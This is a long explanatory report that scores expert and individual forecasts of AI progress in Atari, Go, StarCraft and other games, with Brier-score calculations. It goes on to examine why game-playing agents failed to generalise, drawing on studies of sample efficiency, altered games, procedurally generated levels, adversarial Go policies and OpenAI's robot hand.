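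For 2017 he extended the same trend lines by another year. He gave an 80% chance that the best median score would be between 300 and 500%, which allowed for either steady or moderately exponential growth. He gave a 60% chance that it would be between 400 and 500%, which required exponential growth. He warned that scores might level off first. He also added forecasts on other subjects, some of which he had thought up in a few minutes.

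### Eleven forecasts for 2017

A year later, Brundage (2018) graded his own forecasts in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*. Marc Bellemare, one of the creators of the Atari test software, helped him judge the Atari results. The last column below is the squared difference between Brundage's confidence and the outcome.

| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Confidence | What happened | True? | Squared error |
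|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best median Atari score of 300–500% | 80% | A system called Ape-X reached 434% | Yes | 0.0400 |
| Best median Atari score of 400–500% | 60% | The same result | Yes | 0.1600 |
| Best mean Atari score of 1,500–4,000% | 60% | Some means passed 1,500% | Yes | 0.1600 |
| No human-level AI | 95% | None appeared | Yes | 0.0025 |
| More than 120% on Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | No system managed it reliably | No | 0.4900 |
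| More than 120% on Labyrinth, DeepMind's set of 3D tasks | 60% | Mean 165%, median 133.5% | Yes | 0.1600 |
| Something "really impressive" in transfer learning | 70% | Good papers, but no standout | No | 0.4900 |
| Better-than-human speech recognition on most benchmarks | 60% | Noise and accents still caused trouble | No | 0.3600 |
| No human beats AlphaGo in a five-game match | 90% | Champion Ke Jie lost 3–0 | Yes | 0.0100 |
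| Deep learning in a top-three bot at the annual StarCraft contest | 60% | The fourth-placed bot used it | No | 0.3600 |
| An agent matches the 2016 algorithm A3C on Atari with 5% of its data | 70% | A system called Rainbow did so | Yes | 0.0900 |

The Brier score is the average of the last column:

$$\frac{2.3225}{11} \approx 0.21$$

Brundage reported 0.22. His published calculation has twelve terms, and the extra one, 0.6² = 0.36, appears to come from a side forecast that either of two particular techniques would contribute to the impressive result in transfer learning. He had marked this forecast as not applicable and said he would not count it, but he seems to have left it in the sum, which gives 2.6825 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.22.

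Either figure is only a little better than the 0.25 he would have scored by always saying 50%. That is partly because he made few confident forecasts, and a forecaster who mostly says 60 or 70% can't get a very low Brier score even when the probabilities are right. His calibration was good. His probabilities add up to 7.75, so he expected between seven and eight of the eleven forecasts to come true, and seven did. He called the 95% forecast a "freebie", though leaving it out only raises the average to 0.23.

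The forecasts based on a trend did best. The three about mean and median Atari scores average 0.12, while the other eight average 0.245, about the same as guessing. Three forecasts are a small sample, and a single result decided two of them, but Brundage drew the same lesson. He had relied on a few optimistic experts for speech recognition and Montezuma's Revenge. For transfer learning, he had gone by how fashionable the topic was, and he later realised that researchers may work on a subject because it is difficult.

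Montezuma's Revenge is a treasure hunt in which a player can go a long time without scoring. A 2016 system had scored well over 120% on it in one training run, but its creators could not reproduce the result with other random starting points. Brundage had not said whether a single run like that would count, and he marked the forecast as false.

Brundage had been more careful to define what would count as progress in transfer, the ability to carry skills from one task to another. A paper in *Science* or *Nature*, a keynote talk at a major conference, widespread press coverage, or agreement among seven out of ten experts would have been enough. Sebastian Ruder, a specialist whom he consulted, thought most experts would see significant progress but would struggle to agree on one achievement. Transfer therefore did not improve as fast as Brundage expected that year, although Atari scores did.

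All four misses overestimated progress. Some questions made this more likely, since a forecast of "more than 120%" can only miss by being too high. But the StarCraft and speech forecasts were simply too optimistic.

### What the extra computing power bought

Ape-X accounts for the first two successes in the table. It ran many players at once, and they picked out useful experiences and sent them to a central learner, so it could train on far more play than earlier systems. Bellemare agreed that Ape-X's result was the best available, but warned that the result partly reflected how much computing power researchers now had.

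Rainbow's 223% was the best median score Brundage knew of from a system using resources comparable to those of the 2016 papers. Rainbow combined several recent improvements in reinforcement learning and showed that they worked well together. Brundage thought a longer run or a few more additions might have taken it past 300%, but nobody had shown this. The systems with high mean scores had also used somewhat more data than usual, 300 million frames per game instead of 100 or 200 million.

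Bellemare's view was that none of the three score forecasts had come true if one compared systems with equal computing power. Marking them as false changes their squared errors to 0.64, 0.36 and 0.36, and the overall result becomes:

$$\frac{2.3225 - 0.36 + 1.36}{11} \approx 0.30$$

That is clearly worse than guessing. Brundage set no limit on computing power, so he could fairly mark the forecasts as true. But the 434% figure is a poor guide to how quickly the learning methods themselves were improving.

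His last forecast in the table did control for the amount of play. It came true, though it was hard to check because the A3C paper did not appear to state how many frames A3C had used. He saw from a graph that Rainbow had roughly caught up with A3C at 10 million frames. Bellemare at first assumed that A3C had used 320 million frames, which would have meant that Rainbow had needed 7 or 8% as many and the forecast had failed. After comparing several papers, he raised his estimate for A3C to about a billion frames and changed his answer.

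In the twelfth forecast, which had a later deadline, Brundage gave a 50% chance that an AI system would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) reports that DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 on 19 December 2018. The forecast came true, but a 50% forecast adds 0.25 to the sum whether or not it comes true.

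### The survey's game milestones

The 2016 survey, best known for its forecast of when HLMI will arrive, also asked about 32 narrower tasks. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full wording of the tasks and the raw answers. Each researcher saw only four of the tasks, chosen at random, so the forecasts for each game come from a few dozen people.

As with HLMI, the survey asked some people for a year and others for a probability. The first deadline for the probabilities was ten years away, in mid-2026. The combined forecasts below come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

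*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023), by Patrick Levermore of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, compared the tasks with what AI systems had achieved. So did *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), an essay for the magazine *Asterisk* by the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander. The two gave the same verdict on each of the six tests below. The last column is this report's own reading of the survey's wording, not a published verdict. "Open" means that neither writer had found a system that qualified by 2023, though later systems may qualify.

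| Milestone | Answers | Even chance, combined forecast | Even chance, people asked for a year | Chance by 2026, people asked for a probability | Both writers, 2023 | Fresh reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outperform professional testers on all Atari games with no game-specific knowledge | 38 | 2025 | 2026 | 50% | Not met | Met by DeepMind's Agent57 in 2020 |
| Outperform novices on half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play | 33 | 2023 | 2021 | 40% | Not met | Open |
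| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players at least half the time from a video of the screen | 24 | 2022 | 2021 | 70% | Not met | Open; AlphaStar met an easier version |
| Beat the best humans on new levels of Angry Birds | 39 | 2019 | 2020 | 90% | Not met | Open |
| Play a random computer game as well as a novice after less than ten minutes | 44 | 2028 | 2026 | 25% | Not met | Open |
| Beat the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played | 42 | 2034 | 2024 | 10% | Not met | Open |

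The answers for Go varied greatly with the wording of the question. People asked for a year put a 50% chance 8.5 years away, in late 2024. People asked for a probability gave 10% within ten years and 25% within twenty. The survey assigned people to these groups at random, and its combined forecast of 2034 falls between their answers. With about 20 people in each group, chance may explain part of the gap. But people asked for a probability were also less optimistic about StarCraft, the random game and the 20-minute Atari test, so the wording probably had a real effect.

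### Agent57 and the Atari milestone

The Atari milestone came much sooner than expected. Under both wordings of the question, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2026, and those asked to name a year gave a 10% chance by 2021. In March 2020, *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reported a DeepMind system that scored above the human baseline in all 57 games of the standard set.

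The best earlier systems had come close, passing the baseline in 51 or 52 games, but they often learned nothing in the rest. The two main difficulties were delayed rewards and rare rewards. In Skiing, the player races downhill through gates and loses five seconds for each one missed, but the game gives its reward only at the end. The agent has to work out which of its thousands of moves lost it time. In games such as Montezuma's Revenge, a player may need hundreds of actions to get a first reward, so an agent that learns only from rewards has nothing to learn from.

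Agent57 dealt with this in three main ways:

1. It gave itself an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, both within a round of play and over its whole training. This kept it exploring when the game paid nothing. One network estimated this reward and a separate one estimated the game's own, so that the two signals did not interfere.
2. It learned 32 ways of playing at once. Some put a lot of weight on novelty and looked only a short way ahead, while others mostly pursued points and looked much further.
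3. Before each round, a small program chose one of the 32 according to which had recently scored well, so the agent could explore more in some games than in others.

Agents needed a higher discount factor to take more distant rewards into account. At DQN's 0.99, a reward 1,000 decisions away, about a minute of play, counted for 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004 of its full value, so missing a gate near the start of a ski run had practically no effect on what the agent learned. Agent57 used discount factors as high as 0.9999, at which the same reward counted for about 0.90 of its value.

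Within days Grace, who led the survey, asked whether this settled the forecast. She went through four questions:

1. Did Agent57 outperform professional game testers? It did in at least 49 games, where the baseline came from DeepMind's tester. She assumed that the baselines for the other eight met a similar standard.
2. Did it do so without game-specific knowledge? Her impression was that it did, though she said that she did not know the technical details well.
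3. Did this cover all Atari games? Agent57 played 57 out of several hundred. But Bellemare's team had picked 50 of those at random from a longer list, so success on them suggested that a good laboratory could handle the rest within a year. She saw one risk, that after eight years of work on the same 57 games researchers had developed methods that happened to suit them.
4. Was anything else wrong with the result? She knew of nothing, but suggested waiting a few weeks.

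Grace concluded that the task was "more likely than not" feasible, but the evidence supports a slightly firmer conclusion. The task in the survey was to beat professional testers, with no limit on practice, and Agent57 did so in every game in the standard set. Badia and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline may understate what humans can do, but this doesn't change the conclusion because the question was not about the best players.

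Alexander's table describes the milestone as beating "the best human Atari players", which may explain why he counted it as unmet. Levermore also marked it as false. AI Impacts published Levermore's scoring on the same blog as Grace's post, so both answers appear there.

### How much play it took

*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) reports that Agent57 needed as many as 78 billion frames to pass the tester's score. At 60 frames a second, that is about 41 years of continuous play, though Agent57 ran many copies of a game at once.

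Their paper introduced a successor, MEME, which beat the baseline in all 57 games within 390 million frames. Part of the gain came from using each piece of experience to train all 32 ways of playing, whereas Agent57 trained only the one that had collected it. MEME also calculated its training targets with the current network. DQN and Agent57 had used an older copy, which slowed the spread of new information. MEME kept an older copy only to identify and ignore updates that would push an estimate too far from that copy's. Agent57 needed 35 times as much play as MEME in the typical game and 721 times as much in Skiing.

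| Player or test | Frames per game | Hours of play | Compared with the tester's practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The survey's 20-minute milestone | 72,000 | 0.33 | One sixth |
| Atari 100k, a test of fast learning | 400,000 | 1.9 | About the same |
| Human tester's practice | 432,000 | 2 | – |
| DQN (2015) | 200 million | 926 | About 460 times |
| MEME (2022) | 390 million | 1,806 | About 900 times |
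| Agent57 (2020) | Up to 78 billion | 361,000 | About 180,000 times |

Even MEME practised each game for up to 75 days, so its success is weak evidence about the survey's 20-minute milestone. Atari 100k comes closer, but it still allows more than five times as much play as the survey did. Kapturowski and colleagues argue that allowing so little play encourages researchers to concentrate on games where exploring is easy, and they doubt that an agent starting from scratch could learn some of the others at all. The survey required an agent to outperform novices in only half the games, so an agent could reach the milestone without learning those hard games.

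The Go milestone also limits practice. The survey estimated that AlphaGo had played a hundred million games against itself, while the champion Lee Sedol had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. A program would therefore have to manage with 2,000 times fewer games than AlphaGo. The random-game milestone instead tests whether a system can transfer what it has learned from other games, since it lets the system train on as many of those as its makers like and restricts practice only on the new one.

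Three of the six milestones limited how much a system could practise, and neither Levermore nor Alexander thought any system had met one of them by 2023. For the other three, laboratories could train systems on as much play as they could afford. With this approach, Agent57 beat the testers and AlphaStar came close in StarCraft, but no system had similar success in Angry Birds.

### Near misses in StarCraft and Angry Birds

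AlphaStar's 5–0 win satisfied Brundage's forecast but not the survey's, which required a machine to beat the best players at least half the time. Korzekwa reports that MaNa seems to have finished 13th in that year's main professional circuit, and that one series does not show AlphaStar was generally the stronger player. How it compared with humans also depended on how fast it was allowed to give commands. The survey also specified that the machine play from video of the screen, while AlphaStar received data about the units directly from the game. In 2020 Grace thought AI was close to the StarCraft milestone but that nobody had met it exactly as stated.

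Angry Birds is a puzzle game in which players knock down towers of blocks with a catapult, and programs compete at it in an annual contest. The respondents' most confident forecast of the six was for Angry Birds. Those asked to name a year gave programs an even chance of outplaying humans by 2020 and a 90% chance by 2022, but Alexander found in 2023 that humans were still ahead. Grace noted that the contest's website had cited the survey as pressure to do better.

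The failure may be partly due to a lack of effort. The survey asked only what was feasible, so the forecast may have been right about that. Contest results show what the entrants can do, but they are weaker evidence of what DeepMind could have achieved with the effort it put into StarCraft. Still, respondents had given a 90% chance to something they apparently thought easy, and seven years later nobody had publicly done it.

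### Scoring all 32 tasks

Levermore scored the answers of people who had been asked how many years it would take for a task to reach a given probability of being feasible. By February 2023, about six and a half years had passed since the survey, but he used the probabilities for five and a half years after it because "feasible" meant that a laboratory could do the task within a year. He rounded each probability down to the nearest one that respondents had been asked about, or up to 10% if it was lower. For example, a task with a 10% chance after three years and a 50% chance after ten counted as a 10% forecast.

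He judged that ten of the 32 tasks had happened, with a 90% confidence interval of seven to fifteen. He first published a Brier score of 0.19 and revised it to 0.21 two days later. The list of verdicts in Levermore's revised version makes it possible to rebuild the figure:

| Rounded forecast | Tasks | Happened | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |
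| 50% | 7 | 3 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Total | 32 | 10 | 6.80, an average of 0.21 |

Levermore had changed his mind about two tasks. He had apparently first counted the StarCraft task as met, but a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way, so the whole increase comes from the other task. It required a machine to explain its moves in any game that machines play well, in a way that "feels concise and complete to a layman". This counted as a 10% forecast, so changing it to met raised its squared error from 0.01 to 0.81.

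The Atari milestone also counted as a 10% forecast. Whether Agent57 met it is disputed. If it did, the total rises to 7.60 and the average to 0.24, and the experts lose most of their advantage over someone who always says 50%.

Levermore also tested whether the experts should have been more or less optimistic. Their revised score would have been 0.26 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner. He took this as a modest reason to trust their other dates. But his rounding exaggerates the effect of small shifts. The 90% point for Angry Birds was six years away, just beyond his cutoff. Bringing it forward by a tenth turns the 50% forecast into a 90% one and raises its squared error from 0.25 to 0.81.

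The experts had some idea which tasks would come first. When Levermore shuffled their forecasts at random among the tasks, the score was 0.31, much worse than the real one. That was a single shuffle, but the experts also beat the average over all possible shuffles of the rounded forecasts, which is about 0.27. However, someone who knew only that ten of the 32 tasks would be achieved, and gave each a 31% chance, would have scored 0.215, almost exactly the same as the experts. This comparison is a little unfair to the experts, because nobody knew the total in 2016 and the rounding pushed many of their probabilities down.

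### Did games lag behind text?

Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster in text and coding than the experts expected, and more slowly in games and robotics. His figures support the first conclusion much better than the second.

Three of the tasks involved writing (simple Python programs, a school essay and a bestselling novel), and three involved answering questions (factual, open-ended and without a definite answer). The experts' rounded probabilities for these six add up to 1.0, so they expected about one success, but Levermore counted four.

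The probabilities for the six game milestones add up to 1.8 expected successes, but he counted none. The shortfall comes mainly from StarCraft, Angry Birds and the 20-minute Atari test, each forecast at 50%, and counting Agent57 would reduce it by at least half. The list also included a poker task, which he counted as met at 90%. In robotics, the experts expected 0.7 successes from folding laundry, running a five-kilometre race and assembling LEGO, and he counted none. Two shortfalls this small could easily be chance. Progress in text was a real surprise, and progress in games looks slow mainly by comparison.

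### Why judges disagree

Alexander counted eleven tasks as achieved by June 2023. His list matches Levermore's except for the school essay, which had to earn high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. Alexander counted it as achieved in 2023, the median forecast date. Levermore applied the same wording but wanted a documented case, and he had found no essay written entirely by ChatGPT that had earned a high mark. He sent a ChatGPT essay to a friend who taught history, and she gave it 5 out of 9. He later thought that GPT-4 met the standard but did not update the post.

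Levermore and Alexander agreed on everything else, but their agreement is weaker evidence because their judgments were not independent. Levermore's revised post thanks Alexander for comments on a draft.

People also disagreed about whether AI had reached the survey's poker milestone. The survey gave AI an even chance of playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker by 2019. That year, a program called Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. One of them was Chris Ferguson, who won the World Series main event in 2000. Alexander's three judges agreed that Pluribus qualified, but Grace was less sure because the World Series includes several kinds of poker. Readers replied that the main event is no-limit hold'em, though one of them pointed out that its tables seat nine or ten and that a tournament rewards exploiting weak players, which Pluribus did not do.

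Alexander thought the experts' 2016 dates were close to "just right", with six tasks arriving earlier than their median and six later. He became more sceptical after AI Impacts repeated the survey with the same tasks in 2022. The 2022 respondents expected the poker milestone in 2027, eight years after Pluribus. They also expected the full Atari milestone in 2027, seven years after Agent57, although Alexander did not count that as another mistake.

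All six game dates moved back:

| Milestone | Median date in 2016 | Median date in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All Atari games | 2026 | 2027 |
| Half of Atari games in 20 minutes | 2021 | 2027 |
| StarCraft | 2021 | 2025 |
| Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 |
| Random new game | 2026 | 2032 |
| Go with human-scale practice | 2024 | 2032 |

The forecast dates moved back by an average of just under five years in the six years between the surveys. Alexander found a median delay of three years across all 32 tasks. He suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds about right for a problem of a given difficulty, whatever the current date. The forecasts for games fit this explanation well. Experts put Angry Birds about four years away in 2016 and two years away in 2022, and in both surveys it was the game they expected machines to master first.

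### The ten-year forecasts due in 2026

Levermore left out the people who had been asked for a probability, because their first deadline was still three years off. It has now passed, but the published verdicts are from 2023 and can't settle it. They do show what is at stake. Suppose that Agent57 counts and that no system has met the other five game milestones:

$$\frac{0.81 + 0.49 + 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.0625 + 0.01}{6} \approx 0.30$$

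The terms are for Angry Birds, StarCraft, all Atari games, half of Atari games, the random game and Go. Angry Birds alone contributes almost half of the total. If a program had beaten the best human players at it by mid-2026, the score would fall to 0.16.

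## Why did skill at games not carry over to the real world?

The programs that beat people at Atari, Go and Dota 2 in the 2010s did not go on to do other kinds of work. Experiments published from 2016 onwards found that such programs needed far more practice than people do, and that a small change to a game could undo what they had learned. Some had memorised levels, and even a Go program much stronger than any human could lose to a simple trick. Skills learned in simulation were also hard to transfer to robots, because no simulator copies the physical world exactly. But engineers have since applied the programs' learning methods to video compression, mathematics and language models, each time after finding a substitute for the game's score.

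### How much practice the programs needed

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), by Brenden Lake and colleagues, used the 1983 Atari game Frostbite to compare how people and DQN learn. In Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. Landing on a white floe adds a piece to the igloo and turns the floe blue. The player must avoid the water, geese and bears, and get inside the finished igloo before time runs out.

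DQN played for 38 days, compared with the tester's two hours, and replayed each frame from memory about eight more times. Yet in a controlled test it scored less than 10% of the tester's level. Later variants reached 83% and 96%, but they also learned slowly. After two hours of play, the 83% variant was below 3.5% of the tester's level, while random play gets about 1.5%. The variant reached 19% after 116 hours and 46% after 231 hours.

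Two of the researchers then watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and tried the game themselves. They matched or beat the tester's score after at most 15 to 20 minutes of practice. The trial was informal and both players had studied the game's structure, so the exact times are not reliable. But DQN was so far behind that a more careful trial would hardly change the conclusion.

Lake and colleagues suggest that people learn a game quickly because they work out what its objects do and what the player is trying to achieve. They start with concepts such as object, space and agent, use them to build a rough model of the game, and plan with that model. A person can see that the igloo is the goal without earning points for it. DQN depended on the points for each floe, and without them it would have had to build a whole igloo by accident before it learned anything. Gill Pratt, a roboticist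 at DARPA, the US military's research agency, described a similar gap in Player.One's *Google DeepMind Atari Demo Is Impressive But AI Doesn't Scare DARPA Roboticist*. He said machines could by then tell a soda bottle from a pair of glasses but did not know what either was for.

The ratio of 38 days to two hours should not be taken literally, because an adult has spent decades looking at things and moving around before first playing Frostbite. The comparison still supports the main point, since the adult could use all that earlier experience in a new game, whereas DQN started each game from scratch.

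OpenAI's Dota 2 program took practice much further. In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base in matches that last about 45 minutes, and each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. In April 2019 the program, OpenAI Five, beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none. OpenAI (2019) reported that it had played against itself for the equivalent of about 45,000 years over ten months. The researchers had expected to need new algorithms for long-range planning, but found that existing ones worked at a larger scale. They acknowledged that so much experience "can be impractical outside of a game or simulated environment".

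OpenAI Five played a reduced version of Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that it could handle 17 of the 117 heroes, the characters that players choose between. Hand-written scripts decided the order in which it bought items. At each step it received about 16,000 numbers describing the match, so it never had to interpret the screen. Its reward included points for things like gathering resources, which members of the OpenAI team had chosen based on their knowledge of the game.

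OpenAI also tried training with up to 25 heroes. After several weeks the program played the larger set about as well as the top 5% of human players, but it was improving too slowly to reach professional level before the match against OG.

Dota's publisher and OpenAI both kept making changes, the publisher to the game and OpenAI to its program. To avoid restarting training each time, engineers used a method they called surgery, in which they built a new network that fitted the changed game, copied the old skills into it and resumed training. They did this more than twenty times, which saved a great deal of time during the project. But when they later trained a second agent from scratch on only the final version, using about a fifth of the computing power, it beat the original in over 98% of games.

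OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days, partly to find out whether unusual tactics would beat it. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99.0% (4,075 of 4,117) excluding the 3,140 games that the human side abandoned. Twenty-nine teams beat it, in a total of 42 games. By this test OpenAI Five was a solid player of the restricted game, and its limitations were outside that game.

### Small changes to a familiar game

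Breakout gives a simple way to check what an agent has learned. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained agents on the ordinary game, then changed the layout without allowing further practice. The ball, bricks and paddle behaved as before.

They tested A3C, one of DeepMind's successors to DQN, against a method of their own. Their Schema Network learns small rules of cause and effect, such as what happens to a ball next to a paddle. To play, it picks a reward that looks reachable and reasons backwards to the actions that would produce it. Average scores were as follows:

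| Change to Breakout | A3C, screen only | A3C with object data | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Target bricks that reappear elsewhere when hit | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls to keep in the air, no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

In another test, some colours of brick gave a point and others took one away. During training the colours were arranged at random. When the researchers then put all the good bricks on one side, A3C showed no preference for that side. It had learned responses that worked for the layouts it knew, without learning which bricks caused which rewards.

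The comparison favours the Schema Network in some ways. The network's inventors ran the comparison, and they supplied the objects in the image so that the network did not have to find them. Giving A3C the same information helped with the moved paddle and the juggling, but not with the other two changes. The table also has no score for A3C on the ordinary game, so it does not show how far A3C's score fell. The Schema Network itself worked only in simple worlds without chance events.

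*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) avoids some of these problems by comparing three trained agents' scores on Atari games with their scores on altered versions, including some that should be easier. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. The agents scored between 31 and 33 in normal traffic. When the researchers stopped all the cars, leaving nothing to dodge, one agent scored 7 and the other two scored 0. In Frostbite, the agents' scores fell from between 278 and 301 to between 4 and 11 when the researchers moved the ice floes to easier positions.

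Colour could matter as much as layout. In Breakout, one agent scored 413 when every brick was red but only 4 when the paddle and ball changed colour. Another agent still scored 256 after that second change. Agents evidently differ in what they come to rely on, which is not apparent from their scores in the normal game.

### Memorised levels

OpenAI researchers built CoinRun to tell whether a high score comes from skill or from memory. It is a simple platform game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin, and a program can generate as many different levels as anyone wants. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on sets of levels of different sizes and tested them on levels they had never played. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agents completed:

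| Levels in training | DQN's network design: training levels | DQN's network design: new levels | Deeper network: training levels | Deeper network: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

Agents trained on 100 levels were nearly perfect on those levels but failed a third of new ones. A person who had finished 100 levels of such a simple game would presumably not have this trouble with the next one. Agents needed even more variety to handle new mazes. Those trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of the mazes they had trained on and 68% of new ones, and the gap closed only at around 128,000 training mazes.

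The following year, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to a collection of 16 games called Procgen. Agents had to train on up to 10,000 levels of a game before they played new levels as well as old ones.

Their most telling experiment imitated how researchers train agents on Atari. The agent played the levels in a fixed order, moving on only after it finished each one. In most games it became competent at the first several levels and appeared to make good progress. When the researchers shuffled the levels, its performance collapsed, and they concluded that it had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

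This weakness can be partly overcome. In both sets of experiments, deeper networks did better on new levels, and in CoinRun so did agents trained with some randomness or with parts of the screen covered. But progress was slow. Four years after Procgen appeared, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) still described significant gaps between performance on training levels and on new levels in all 16 games for PPO, the widely used algorithm that had also trained OpenAI Five.

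Learning quickly and coping with new levels are separate skills. *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses Atari 100k to test the first and Procgen to test the second. An agent could do well on either benchmark and still know only one game at a time. A new level of CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, comes from the same generator as the old levels and has the same character, coin and controls, whereas an unfamiliar job differs from earlier jobs in far more than its layout.

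### A trick that beats superhuman Go programs

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board and capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a program that learned by playing itself, is far stronger than the best humans. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it.

The attacking program, or adversary, played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move.

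The adversary plays Go so poorly that amateurs can beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. The same trick worked on other strong Go programs, and a human expert learned to use it without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of such positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence and two others:

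- **Training on known examples.** The improved KataGo never lost to the original adversary. After further training, using 8% of the computing power spent on the defence, the adversary's win rate rose from 0% to 92%.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** The researchers ran nine rounds, and the final version of KataGo beat nearly all the earlier attacks. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games against it.
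- **A different kind of network.** The researchers built a professional-level Go program on a vision transformer, a design that processes images differently from KataGo's network. It fell for the ring as well.

The third result makes it unlikely that the network design is the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only against itself rarely reaches positions that neither side would choose, so it can keep misjudging rings through millions of games.

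The attackers could consult KataGo's network as often as they liked, so they found this weakness more easily than an ordinary opponent could have. KataGo is also still an excellent player against anyone who doesn't know the trick. But no one could have told from its win rate against normal opponents that it misunderstood something a novice can learn in minutes. Outside games, a system will meet situations that never came up in its training, and some people will deliberately look for its weaknesses.

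### From the simulator to a robot hand

In May 2017, OpenAI set out to teach a human-like robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube, because it thought such dexterity would lay the foundation for general-purpose robots. By July, a simulated hand could solve the cube. A year later, according to OpenAI, the real hand could only rotate a plain block.

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) reports that the same commands moved the joints of the real hand and its simulated copy to visibly different positions. On the real hand, the way two linked finger joints moved depended on where they already were, which the simulator had simplified. The cube caused difficulties too, because its 26 outer pieces rub against each other and give slightly under pressure, and a face that is a few degrees out of line can stop its neighbours from turning.

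The team improved the simulator, but mostly got round the problem by training the agent on many different simulators. Training began with one set of conditions. As the agent succeeded, the program widened the range of physical properties and appearances, so that the real hand would be one more variation. According to VentureBeat, the agent accumulated 13,000 simulated years of experience.

OpenAI announced that its robot hand solved the Rubik's Cube 60% of the time, and 20% of the time from the hardest scrambles. Both figures come from the same ten trials on a single scramble. The hand got at least halfway through the solution in six trials and finished it in two. Six out of ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

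OpenAI's agent learned to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube without dropping it, while existing software worked out which faces to turn. BBC's *Robot hand solves Rubik’s cube, but not the grand challenge* points out that a machine MIT engineers built for the purpose had solved a cube in 0.38 seconds in 2018. OpenAI's result is impressive because the hand was not designed for cubes and the agent had never touched a real one. It is some evidence that skill learned in a simulator can carry over to the real world. But it took more than two years, a cage specially equipped with cameras and motion tracking, and much engineering for one object, and the hand still often failed.

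### What a game supplies

A game gives a learning program a fast and exact simulator. OpenAI Five collected 250 years of Dota experience for every day of training, and it practised on the same game it later played against OG. A physical robot practises in real time, and MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik’s Cube* notes that nobody can build a virtual model with exactly the same physics and materials as the real thing.

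A game can also be restarted without harm, so an agent can lose at Breakout a million times as it learns. A robot that learns by trial and error can break itself or hurt someone, and somebody has to pick up the cube each time it falls. In medicine or business, an experiment may take months, and a bad one cannot be undone.

Games also have a clear measure of success. Even so, wins in Dota were too infrequent to guide learning on their own, and the team had to add rewards during each game. Most jobs have no agreed score. Two people can disagree about whether a report is good or a kitchen is clean, and using a number such as length or speed in place of their judgment may reward the wrong thing.

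Finally, the rules of a game usually stay the same while the agent learns them. Dota was a partial exception because its rules changed during training, but each change required work by engineers and more training. In the real world, prices, laws, customers and colleagues change all the time, and people keep working without stopping to retrain.

In April 2016 Hassabis said that DeepMind wanted to build an AI that could do everything a rat can do. In the online discussion *Deepmind Plans for Rat-Level AI*, one commenter replied that Atari and Go could be simulated perfectly, so DeepMind could generate as much data as it liked, whereas data for most real problems was strictly limited. Another answered that the internet held libraries of text and billions of hours of video, and that networks could learn from these and transfer what they learned to other tasks. The shortage of real-world data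 is roughly why game-playing agents stayed in games, and language models later got around it by learning from the internet, as the second commenter had described.

### The methods that did carry over

When methods from games have worked elsewhere, engineers have usually found a task with a fast simulator or an automatic checker, then trained a new system for it rather than reusing one trained on Go or Atari.

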